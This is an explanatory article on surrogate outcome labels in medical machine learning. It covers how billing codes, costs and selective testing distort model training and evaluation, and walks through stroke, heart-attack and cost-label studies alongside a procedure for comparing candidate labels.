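# Surrogate outcome labels in medical machine learning

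## What a surrogate label is and how a medical model is scored

Medical machine learning models use a patient's data to estimate whether the patient has a condition or will develop one. Developers train and test many of these models on outcomes that hospitals, insurers and laboratories recorded for other purposes. Such an outcome is a surrogate label when it stands in for the condition that doctors care about, as when a billing code for stroke stands in for the stroke itself. The record and the condition agree for many patients, but where they differ, the model's published score measures how well its estimates match the record, not the condition.

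For example, a 66-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden dizziness. The doctor diagnoses an inner-ear disorder and sends her home. She has actually had a stroke, caused by a blocked small artery at the back of her brain, but nobody scans her. Her record has a code for vertigo and none for stroke, so a researcher who later builds a dataset from the hospital's files labels her "no stroke".

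She is invented, but patients like her are not rare. A review, *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness*, puts stroke at 3.2–5.5% of emergency visits for dizziness and vertigo, but at 24% in the studies that gave every patient an MRI scan. Part of that gap may come from which patients those studies enrolled; the rest is probably stroke that ordinary care does not find. In Hamburg, Biedermann, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Association of non-invasive atrial cardiomyopathy markers with cerebral stroke lesions*, found stroke lesions on the brain scans of 152 out of 1,794 residents, and only 19 of the 152 had a known stroke. A dataset that used known stroke as its label would have missed seven in eight of the people with lesions. (The team had left out 38 people who reported a past stroke but showed no lesion, so its counts hide any errors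 in the other direction.)

The target condition is the state of the patient that the model should detect or predict, here a stroke. The surrogate label is the recorded outcome used in its place for training or testing, here the presence or absence of a stroke code. The reference standard is whatever is used in testing the model to determine whether each patient counts as having the condition. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, define it more strictly, as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserve "gold standard" for a method free of error. The looser definition fits machine learning better, because the reference standard there is often just the dataset's label column, even if a better one was available.

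Many papers call the column of labels the "ground truth". CLAIM 2024, a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, replaced that phrase with "reference standard" because a label may itself be uncertain. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) note this change in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of programs that look for infection at the roots of teeth.

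### How a model learns from labels

A supervised model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It takes information the hospital had about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and a heart tracing, and returns a score between 0 and 1. A training program compares that score with the patient's label, 1 for stroke and 0 for no stroke, and computes a penalty that grows with the gap between them. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. For the dizzy woman, whose label is 0, a score of 0.8 gives a penalty of 1.61 and a score of 0.1 gives 0.11. The program then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the total penalty and repeats this over the whole dataset, usually many times.

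The score of 0.8 was better, but training pushes the model away from it because nothing in the procedure has access to her brain.

The developer tests the finished model on held-out patients, whose data were not used in training. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training set, but not against wrong labels, since the held-out patients' labels usually come from the same records. If the dizzy woman is among them, flagging her counts as a false alarm and missing her counts as a correct answer. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) makes the same point about software that classifies bone marrow cells: a high score shows agreement with one expert consensus, averaged over one sample, and 94% accuracy against such labels does not mean that the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

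### The scoring measures

Suppose that a model examines 1,000 patients, and that somebody knows for certain which of them have the condition.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the condition: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
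- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: 80 of 170, or 47%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it: 810 of 830, or 98%.

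Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is 89% here. A model that flagged nobody would reach 90% while missing every patient with the condition. Gitau raises this problem for cells that make up a small part of a marrow sample, and it applies to any uncommon condition.

Predictive values change with prevalence even when the model stays the same. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 8 of them along with 99 patients without it, and its PPV would drop from 47% to 7%. Sensitivity and specificity are steadier, but Cohen and colleagues stress that both vary between settings and patient groups and with the tests that patients have already had. A study that compares severe cases with healthy volunteers can inflate both.

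The table depends on a cut-off, the score above which the model flags a patient, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table gives a rough estimate. It has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the condition and one without. The model flags only the patient with the condition in 80 × 810 = 64,800 pairs. It flags both patients or neither in another 23,400, and each of these ties counts as half. The estimated AUC is therefore (64,800 + 11,700) / 90,000 = 0.85. The model's full scores would break most of the ties and shift the estimate up or down.

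These calculations assume that every patient is in the correct column. The reference standard assigns the columns, and when it is a surrogate label, the results show the model's apparent performance, meaning its score against the label. If the model had flagged the dizzy woman, she would belong among the 80, but using billing codes as the reference standard would put her among the 90.

### Where the labels come from

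*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, an older survey of models for intensive care, explains that surrogates are so common because hospitals collect their data for purposes other than later analysis, and a surrogate is often all that is available. Most labels are one of seven kinds.

- Billing code: a discharge code for cerebral infarction, for a stroke.
- Later event: a stroke within the next month, for the unstable physiology that may precede one.
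- Treatment given: an order for intravenous antibiotics, for a serious infection.
- Spending: next year's cost of care, for how ill the patient is.
- Rule computed from laboratory values: a set rise in blood creatinine, for acute kidney injury.
- Expert reading: a dentist's mark on an X-ray, for infection in the bone.
- Label extracted from a report: the word "pneumonia", which a program finds in a radiologist's text, for pneumonia.

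The quality of surrogate labels varies a good deal, even within one kind. *Can administrative data be used for a national register* (Corbin, Denison and colleagues, 2026) compared New Zealand's hospital codes with a nationwide study in which clinicians identified the stroke patients. The codes identified 83% of the study's strokes, and 77% of the coded strokes were in the study. In the United States, *Comparing Claims Data to Stroke and Bleeding* compared insurance claims with a registry of patients who had a procedure to close off a small pouch of the heart. The claims identified 58.1% of the registry's strokes, with a PPV of 54.1%. Codes for other conditions can do even worse. In *Developing International Classification of Disease code definitions*, a Canadian review of patient charts, codes for acute kidney injury identified 44.4% of the cases that met clinical criteria, although the sample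 was so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

Expert readings can be less trustworthy than they look, because the specialist who examined each case may have seen only the data given to the model. One family of commercial dental programs reached a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with two people's reading of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study that used three-dimensional scans, which two specialists read blind. Alkhattab and Bokhary, who compared the two results, caution that the studies also differed in size and patients, so the reference standard can't account for the whole gap.

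### Recording mistakes and labels that measure something else

A label can be wrong because someone recorded the right thing badly or because it records a different thing. If flawless record-keeping would make the label agree with the target condition, the problem is in the recording. Otherwise, the label measures something else.

Many of the New Zealand errors were recording errors. Of the 300 strokes that the codes missed, 102 had a stroke code as a secondary diagnosis, but the researchers had counted only principal diagnoses. The clinicians' study also missed strokes. The team audited two hospitals where many coded strokes were missing from that study, and found that 33 of 43 such cases were real strokes at one hospital and 10 of 24 at the other. Some of these patients had never reached the stroke service, while others had died soon after admission or arrived while the specialist nurse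 was on leave. The reference standard was itself a surrogate label, and correcting the count raised the PPV of the codes at the first hospital from 62% to 91%.

Recording mistakes do limited damage to training if they occur at random across patients. Suppose the codes miss one stroke in five, whoever the patient is, and never record a stroke that didn't happen. A patient with a true risk of 50% then has a 40% chance of a stroke label, and a patient with a true risk of 10% has an 8% chance. The chance of a label is always lower than the true risk, but the order of patients by risk is unchanged, so with enough data a model can still learn to rank them correctly.

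Label errors that are more common in some groups of patients than in others (differential label error) distort a model's ranking of patients by risk. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, estimate from Florida data that doctors miss strokes roughly twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they test Black patients less. A model trained on those records will tend to underrate stroke risk in Black patients. Corbin and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how well the codes identified strokes. The two findings are compatible because the New Zealand comparison started with patients whose stroke a hospital had recognised, so it could not detect strokes that every doctor missed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warned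 that a model built on health data can reproduce such errors and even magnify them.

Even an exact record of what each patient's care cost can misrepresent how ill they are, because people who have trouble getting care cost less at the same level of illness. *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* (Harrison, 2022) recounts how this led a widely used American algorithm to underestimate the needs of Black patients. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls the general problem "proxy-construct mismatch" and gives the example of using hospital readmission as a stand-in for quality of care.

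A label that measures something other than the intended outcome can still be useful, but this has to be tested, because the label's name is little guide to how well it works. The New Zealand team had no disability scores in its administrative data, so it counted a patient as having recovered well if, three months after the stroke, the patient was alive, had not lost a job and had not changed address. A change of address can mean a move into a care home. The label correctly classified 88% of the patients with a good score on the standard disability scale and 82% of those with a poor one.

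### Surrogate endpoints in drug trials

In drug trials, "surrogate" has a related but different meaning. *A framework for the definition and interpretation*, by Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, describes a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a treatment's effect on how patients feel, function or survive. Lower blood pressure and a shrinking tumour are typical examples. American regulators gave early approval to two Alzheimer's drugs, aducanumab and lecanemab, because the drugs cleared amyloid protein from the brain, although the evidence that they slowed mental decline was mixed.

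In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming set two requirements for a surrogate endpoint. It must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters to patients, and the treatment's effect on it must fully capture the treatment's net effect on that outcome.

Even if an endpoint correlates with an outcome across patients, a drug that improves the endpoint may not improve the outcome. The endpoint may not lie on the causal path from the disease to the outcome, and even if it does, the drug may help or harm patients in some other way. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink live longer than those whose tumours do not. Yet across 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that free the immune system to attack tumours, the effects on shrinkage and survival had a correlation of only 0.57. In the classic case of this failure, drugs given after a heart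 attack suppressed irregular heartbeats as intended, and doctors were prescribing them to hundreds of thousands of patients a year when a placebo-controlled trial showed that they tripled the death rate.

A surrogate label for a detection model has to meet an easier standard than a surrogate endpoint in a drug trial, because it only has to agree with the target condition in each patient and doesn't have to capture a treatment effect. Tumour shrinkage could therefore be a reasonable label for a model that predicts who will live longer and still be a poor endpoint for comparing two drugs. The easier standard is no longer enough once a hospital uses the model and judges it by the label. If a hospital introduces sepsis alerts and then counts sepsis codes to see whether they helped, the alerts are the treatment and the codes are a surrogate endpoint. Fewer codes may mean less sepsis, or only that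 staff have changed how they code, and a strong correlation between codes and disease before the alerts began does not show which.

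## State the target condition and trace how the label is recorded

Before anyone can judge how good a label is, they have to write down what it stands in for, in more detail than the word "stroke." The statement needs a patient group, a state, a time and a decision. For the dizzy woman's emergency department, it could read: "Among adults who arrive with new dizziness, find those who are having a stroke when the doctor first examines them, so that the doctor can decide whom to send for an MRI scan."

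Each part rules something out. The group excludes patients who arrive with a paralysed arm, whose strokes are easy to recognise and would inflate the model's measured accuracy. The state excludes strokes from years ago that are still visible as scars. The time excludes a stroke next month, which calls for prevention rather than a scan today. The decision limits the model's inputs, since a model that helps a doctor decide whether to order a scan cannot use the result of that scan.

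The developer then describes the label in the same four parts.

| | Target condition | Surrogate label |
|---|---|---|
| Patient group | Adults who arrive with new dizziness | Patients whom the hospital admitted |
| State | A stroke in progress | A discharge code for cerebral infarction |
| Time | At the first examination | After discharge, looking back over the whole stay |
| Decision | Whether to order an MRI scan | How much to bill |

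The two columns differ in every row. The dizzy woman is in the target's patient group, but she could not have received the label because the hospital did not admit her.

### The recording chain

An illness is recorded as a label in five steps: the patient falls ill, seeks care, gets tested, gets a diagnosis and gets a code. At each step, the developer asks which patients with the condition are missed and which patients without it could get the label. Rough answers for stroke follow.

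| Link | Patients with a stroke who drop out | Patients without a new stroke who may join |
|---|---|---|
| Falls ill | People whose stroke causes no symptoms that they notice | People with an illness that resembles a stroke, such as a seizure |
| Seeks care | People who live alone, fear the bill or die at home | People with a resembling illness who are quick to see a doctor |
| Gets a test | People whom the doctor sends home without a scan | People whose scan shows an old stroke that looks recent |
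| Gets a diagnosis | People whose early scan looks normal, so that the doctor settles on vertigo | People whose seizure or migraine the doctor takes for a stroke |
| Gets a code | People whose stroke is only a secondary diagnosis, if the label counts principal ones | People with a past or merely suspected stroke whom the coder enters as new cases |

Each step in recording a stroke can miss cases, and the proportions that remain multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of people with a stroke seek care, doctors scan 85% of those, and they correctly diagnose 95% of the people they scan. If hospital codes then capture 83% of clinician-identified strokes, as the New Zealand codes did, the label includes 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.83 ≈ 60% of all strokes. A study that compares codes with clinicians' diagnoses measures only the 83%.

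Care-seeking is the hardest step to check from hospital data, because a person who stayed at home left no record of the illness. Surveys can supply some of the missing information. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024) pairs diagnosis codes for stroke, brain injury and other conditions with survey questions about whether people have had them. Its main finding is that health records are more reliable, and risk models work better, for people with better access to care.

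### A model of diagnosed stroke

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) trace this chain for a model they trained on electronic health records from the emergency department of a large academic hospital to predict which patients would soon have a stroke. The six strongest predictors were an earlier stroke, an earlier accidental injury, an abnormal breast finding, a history of cardiovascular disease, screening for colon cancer, and acute sinusitis.

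Some of the model's predictors of stroke, such as an earlier stroke and a history of cardiovascular disease, are well-known risk factors. Others, such as a breast lump, a colonoscopy and a blocked sinus, have no obvious connection with the blood supply of the brain, but all involve a patient seeing a doctor about a minor problem or having a screening test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that the model was partly predicting who uses health care. A stroke enters the records only if the patient has symptoms, seeks help, and is tested and diagnosed, and people who see doctors often are more likely to complete each step.

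The list is suggestive but does not prove the point. A small stroke can cause a fall, which would make an accidental injury a real warning sign. Infections can briefly raise the risk of stroke, and so can stopping a patient's blood thinners before a colonoscopy, as doctors sometimes do. The data also included only people who had come to the emergency department at least once, so it left out people who never seek care. A cleaner test would check whether colon screening still predicts stroke in a population that researchers scanned regardless of symptoms, like the residents of Hamburg. If it did not, use of care would be the most likely explanation for the original association.

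Mullainathan and Obermeyer stress that health data measure the model's inputs imperfectly, as well as the outcome. A man with untreated heart disease who has not seen a doctor in ten years has no history of cardiovascular disease in his record, so the model gives him a low risk score. If he then has a stroke that nobody diagnoses, the label records no stroke and the low score looks correct.

Some groups of patients are less likely than others to have their condition recorded. *A Machine Learning Approach to Support Urgent Stroke Triage Using Administrative Data* reports that Black and Hispanic people, women, older people on Medicare (the American public insurance for the elderly) and people in rural areas are less likely to get a stroke diagnosis in time for treatment. It also presents a stroke model that needs no clinical notes or test results, and recommends it especially for emergency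 departments in rural and underserved areas that have few diagnostic tools. A recorded "no stroke" is least reliable at hospitals without those tools, so a developer testing the model there would need a more reliable label than the local discharge codes.

Philip and Ozkaya, whose finding on missed strokes in Black patients appears in the previous section, had to find strokes that the first doctor had not recorded. They looked at return visits to emergency departments in Florida, because a missed stroke often becomes apparent when the patient comes back. They then compared doctors' testing decisions with a machine learning model's estimates of stroke risk to see how differently doctors treated patients of equal risk. Their method may count a stroke that began after the first visit as missed, and it leaves out patients who never return because they die at home or recover without help.

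### Outcomes that exist only for tested patients

A dataset contains a test result only for the patients whom a doctor chose to test, which computer scientists call the selective labels problem. In emergency care, the share of untested patients can be as high as 98–99%, according to Obermeyer's (2023) slides on detecting heart attacks. If the label is "the test found a blocked artery", all untested patients get a 0, the same value as patients whose test showed clear arteries, when their entry should be left blank.

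In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) tried to find out what had been wrong with the untested patients. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to one large American hospital between 2010 and 2015 and repeated much of the analysis on national insurance claims. The definitive test for a heart attack (here, a newly blocked coronary artery) is catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the heart's arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. Some patients first have a stress test, in which doctors monitor the heart under exertion. The researchers trained a model on two-thirds of the visits to predict test results from what the doctor could have known beforehand, then applied it to the remaining third.

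Doctors had not tested many of the patients whom the model rated as high-risk. The doctors may have been wrong, or they may have had information that the model lacked, such as how ill a patient looked and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECG tracings, which they had for some of the patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of these patients and for all the untested patients at highest risk. The original model had overestimated the risk for patients whom doctors chose not to test, so using its predictions to fill in their missing labels would have made those labels wrong in the same way.

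The researchers looked instead at what happened to the untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted major adverse cardiac events, a standard group of serious heart complications. Their reasoning fits in one line. Let μ be the chance of such an event in a patient without a blockage, ζ the extra chance that an untreated blockage brings, and b the share of a group that has a blockage. The group's event rate is then μ + ζb, so

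b = (event rate − μ) / ζ.

In an invented example, 1% of people without a blockage have an event (μ), and the rate is 30 percentage points higher among people with one (ζ). If 4% of a group have an event, then 10% of the group had a blockage, since 1% + 10% × 30% = 4%. We can calculate this even though nobody in the group had the test.

In the real data, the high-risk untested patients had events at rates well above the thresholds at which clinical guidelines recommend testing, and a third of the events led to death. A large fraction of these patients did not get even an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Doctors who recognised the danger but thought the patients too frail for an invasive procedure would at least have ordered one.

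A natural experiment provided a further check, because some emergency teams test more readily than others and patients' arrival time determines which team treats them. Among patients the model rated as high-risk, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most had a one-year death rate 2.5 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 32%. The design cannot fully rule out that teams that test more are also better in other ways. But patients' recorded characteristics were largely balanced across shifts, and patients as a whole did no better on high-testing shifts, so a general difference in quality is not the obvious explanation.

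The study found that doctors also made the opposite mistake of testing too much. It estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 for each year of life they saved, and it found that doctors tested patients with chest pain too often. A model trained to predict who gets a test would have copied both mistakes. The evidence that doctors missed some patients they should have tested is much stronger than the evidence for how many they missed. Estimates ranged from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number actually tested. Statistical methods can correct some accuracy estimates for untested patients, but only under assumptions about why doctors did not test them.

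### How a proxy departs from its target

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) represents these problems in a single causal diagram. One node is the true target, which nobody observes, and another is the proxy recorded in the dataset. Other nodes are the patient's recorded features, information that only the doctor had, and the decision. The paper uses the diagram to identify five sources of bias.

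- Measurement error: the proxy records the target wrongly, as when a coder enters a past stroke as a new one.
- Selective labels: the outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions, as with catheterisation.
- Intervention effects: the decision changes the outcome, as when treatment prevents a death that would otherwise have occurred.
- Selection bias: the patients in the data differ from those on whom a hospital will use the model.
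- Unobservables: the doctor acted on information that the model lacks, such as the ECG.

The paper also separates targets that a decision can change, such as death within a month, from targets that it cannot, such as a fracture on today's X-ray. Targets that a decision can change are open to more sources of bias. A decision can even push the proxy and the target in opposite directions. For example, enrolling patients in a treatment programme may improve their health and raise their medical costs, so a model that uses cost as its proxy would count the improvement as a worsening.

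Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that even correct labels can fail to match what doctors want to know. Labels record what happened under the care patients received, but doctors choosing a treatment usually want to know what would happen under some other course of care, for instance if all patients received the same treatment. Tal calls this difference "target specification bias" and distinguishes it from data entry mistakes and tests that miss the disease. Better labels can reduce those two problems but cannot remove target specification bias, because hospitals cannot record the outcomes of care they did not give.

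Tal's main example is a 1995 project to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat at home. Rich Caruana, then a computer science graduate student, worked on a neural network that predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86. A second program, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors said the likely reason was that they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them.

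Invented death rates make it possible to test both accounts on this case.

| | Treated at home | Treated in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with asthma | 15% | 5% |
| Other patients | 9% | 4% |

If the hospital sends every patient with asthma to intensive care and treats everyone else at home, 5% of the asthma patients die and 9% of the others do. A model that learns these rates from the hospital's records predicts the recorded deaths accurately. But if the hospital used the model to choose whom to send home, it would pick the asthma patients, whose risk of death would triple without intensive care.

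The diagram by Guerdan and colleagues correctly shows the source of the problem, which is that the decision affects the outcome. The hospital counted the deaths correctly, so there is no measurement error, and it knows whether each patient died, so there are no selective labels. The diagram does not show which outcome the model should have predicted.

Tal answers that question with the risk of death under equal care, and in the table the asthma patients do have the higher risk in both columns. But "equal care" can mean either column, and the gap is six percentage points at home and one in intensive care. Tal allows for this when he notes that doctors may want a separate prediction for each treatment. To choose between home and intensive care, doctors need the difference between the columns. Intensive care lowers the risk by 10 points for patients with asthma and 5 for the others. The statement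 of the target therefore has to name the care it assumes, as in "death within 30 days *if treated at home*". For asthma patients, that risk can't be learned from this hospital's records, whatever the label, because the hospital treated none of them at home.

Tal extends the argument to diagnosis, where he thinks the doctor wants to know which diagnosis a patient would receive if everyone with the same symptoms had a timely and accurate work-up. This is less convincing as a separate kind of bias, because whether the dizzy woman is having a stroke is a fact about her brain, and scanning every dizzy patient would establish it in nearly all cases. When a model detects a present condition, the gap is mostly ordinary label error, and a better reference standard can close most of it. Tal is right, though, that even perfect records leave a gap when a model predicts an outcome that treatment can change.

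His remedy comes from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can produce. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal, and when they use it to calibrate a less accurate clock, they include the estimated error in that clock's stated accuracy. Similarly, a developer would report a model's agreement with the label along with an estimate of how far the label departs from the target.

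### Goals that move to fit the data

Developers often know that their label does not fit the clinical goal and use it anyway. In *Burying the Lead* (2025), Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues examined how this happens. They searched two medical literature databases for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 that described developing decision-support models using the free text of health records. The search returned 72 records, of which 10 remained after the team removed duplicates and papers that did not qualify. For each paper, they worked out the ideal label from the stated clinical goal and compared it with the label the developers used. The labels differed in three of the ten papers.

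One model was meant to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists according to a hospital's official priority criteria. Its developers trained it on past decisions that had not always followed those criteria, because too few records followed them and relabelling by hand would have taken too long. Another was meant to find depression doctors were missing in cancer patients, but its labels came from diagnoses doctors had made, so every missed case counted as "no depression". The developers tried several substitutes for the missing diagnoses and found none good enough. A third was meant to recommend the best treatment for lower back pain, but its data showed only which treatment each patient was referred to, not whether the treatment had worked.

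The developers of all three models discussed these problems in their papers but continued by giving more weight to goals that the data could support. The referral and depression projects had each aimed for both better and faster decisions, and when the data ruled out better decisions, the developers continued for the sake of speed. Neither paper discusses whether the two goals depend on each other, although a tool saves little time if staff must check everything it produces. The developers of the back-pain model turned to a technical question, whether adding the text of the records improved the model's predictions. Answering it requires only a label that stays the same from one version of the model to the next, so the label's clinical meaning no longer mattered.

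The short summaries then omitted the caveats. In their abstract, the back-pain developers wrote that text data made models more accurate in "suggesting optimal treatments", which the model could not do. The other two summaries were literally accurate but left out the fact readers most needed. The depression model, for example, identified patients at risk of a *diagnosis* of depression. A reader can catch such a shift by comparing the goal in a paper's introduction with the label in its methods and the claim in its abstract.

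Ten papers on one type of model are too few to show how common the problem is. Kernahan and colleagues also had no access to the datasets and relied largely on what the developers disclosed, so they say only that they observed no mismatch in the other seven papers. They mainly recommend letting the clinical goal determine which data a project collects. In the three papers with a mismatch, the developers had described the dataset they would have needed, but either judged it too costly to build or had no access to one.

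## Compare candidate labels before training

A developer who cannot get the ideal label can often choose among several imperfect ones. For a model meant to identify the sickest patients, an insurer's data might include next year's total costs, next year's emergency costs and the number of chronic illnesses that doctors recorded. The choice affects what the model learns, and it is easy to test because all three labels are already in the data.

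### What a model learns from a surrogate

Take a patient with features x, such as age and blood pressure, and a true risk p(x) of having the target condition. The label can mark this patient as a case in two ways: the patient has the condition and the record shows it, or the patient does not have it and the record is wrong. With enough data, a model trained on the label therefore learns

learned risk = p(x) × label sensitivity + (1 − p(x)) × (1 − label specificity).

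The stroke codes in the first section missed one case in five but still ranked patients correctly by risk. The ranking would stay correct if the codes also marked 2% of healthy patients as cases, but true risks of 0%, 10% and 50% would become learned risks of 2%, 9.8% and 41%. The ranking is always preserved if sensitivity (the share of cases marked) and specificity (the share of healthy patients left unmarked) are the same for everyone and add up to more than 100%. A hospital that treats everyone above a fixed risk would still have to move its cut-off, because a true risk of 20% would appear as 17.6%.

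The ranking of patients by risk can change when the label's error rates vary with x. Suppose two groups of patients each have a true risk of 10%. The label never marks a healthy patient as a case, but it records 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second. The learned risks are then 9% and 6%. If the hospital treats everyone with a learned risk above 8%, it treats the whole first group and nobody in the second. To pass the cut-off, a patient in the second group needs a true risk above 13.3%, compared with 8.9% in the first.

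Training on ten times as many patients would only bring the estimates closer to 9% and 6%. Testing on held-out patients would not expose the problem either, because their labels have the same errors. Even a label that is correct on average can have this problem. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes a health label that is too low for Black patients and too high for White patients, so the errors cancel out overall.

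Withholding the group from the model helps only if the other features do not reveal it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* with a public set of chest X-rays. They changed women's positive training labels to negative and left the test labels alone. With no labels changed, the model's sensitivity was 1 percentage point lower for women than for men. The gap grew to 9 points when they changed 20% of the women's positive labels and to 48 points when they changed all of them. A separate classifier could tell women's X-rays from men's almost perfectly (AUC 0.998), so the model could learn a different rule for each sex.

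In American employment data, where the other features predicted ethnicity poorly (AUC 0.68), changing every positive label in the disadvantaged group widened the gap only from 5 to 9 points, which is within the noise. Sensitivity also fell in the other group, so the small gap did not show that the model was good. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that it may be better to leave a group out of training than to include it with slightly biased labels, but most of the differences they base this on are within the noise, and the X-ray results support the opposite conclusion.

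### The 2019 study of a cost label

The best evidence on label choice in a working medical system comes from the American algorithm whose treatment of Black patients Harrison describes. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to its scores, inputs and training label, which outside researchers rarely get. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply similar tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

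The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

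The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at this large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score to see whether they were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Test results also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

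The researchers found that the score predicted its own label, spending, about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a score without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase shows how large the gap is, but a better model might not match it, because the swap used patients' actual health, which a model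 would have to predict.

The most useful part for a developer is a second experiment. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, using the same inputs for each and again leaving out race. The models differed only in their labels: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. In the remaining third of the data, the researchers looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model. The table gives the share of all costs and all active conditions that these patients accounted for, and the share of them who were Black.

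| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as notably similar, but the patients ranked highest by the conditions model had 41% more active conditions than those ranked highest by the total-cost model, and the share who were Black was nearly twice as large. The conditions model also captured 18.2% of avoidable cost, against 18.7% for the total-cost model, so a hospital that wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost very little by switching to it.

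Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer then began work on a version for general use.

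The study has four main limits.

- It did not measure who benefits from the programme. Like the hospitals, it assumed that the sickest patients benefit most, which may not hold for people too ill for better coordination of care to help.
- Every patient had insurance and attended the same hospital system. The gap could be larger among people without insurance.
- The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, so it misses illnesses that no doctor found. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true gap is wider than the measured one. The blood tests are a partial check, but only for patients who had them.
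- It did not establish why Black patients cost less. The researchers discuss transport, work and child care, discrimination, and distrust of doctors, and cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors.

The team released a synthetic dataset in place of the confidential records, and later researchers have reused it. Their work, described below, supports the original diagnosis. They also report that two natural fixes, giving the model more inputs and including the patient's race, can make the problem worse.

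### How to run the comparison

The 2019 experiment works as a general procedure.

1. List the available labels and find at least one direct measure of health, such as a laboratory value or a scan. If the direct measure is expensive, collect it for a sample of patients.
2. Train one model on each label, with the same patients, inputs and method, so that any difference comes from the label.
3. Score every model on held-out patients against every label and against the direct measure, with each model flagging the same number of people.
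4. Repeat the scoring within each patient group, and compare the direct measure between groups at equal scores.

The third step matters because a model can find more cases simply by flagging more people. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), a study of diagnosis codes as labels, compares two models by how many people with test results in the range for chronic kidney disease each one finds. Among men, the second model found 50% of them and the first found 39%, though they flagged about the same share of men (11% and 12%). Among people aged 65 and over, the second model found 64% and the first found 41%, but the second had flagged 41% of that age group and the first 25%. Among people under 55, the second model found 4% and the first found 12%. These last figures are rough because only 48 people in that group had such results. Still, a single overall score would not have shown the reversal.

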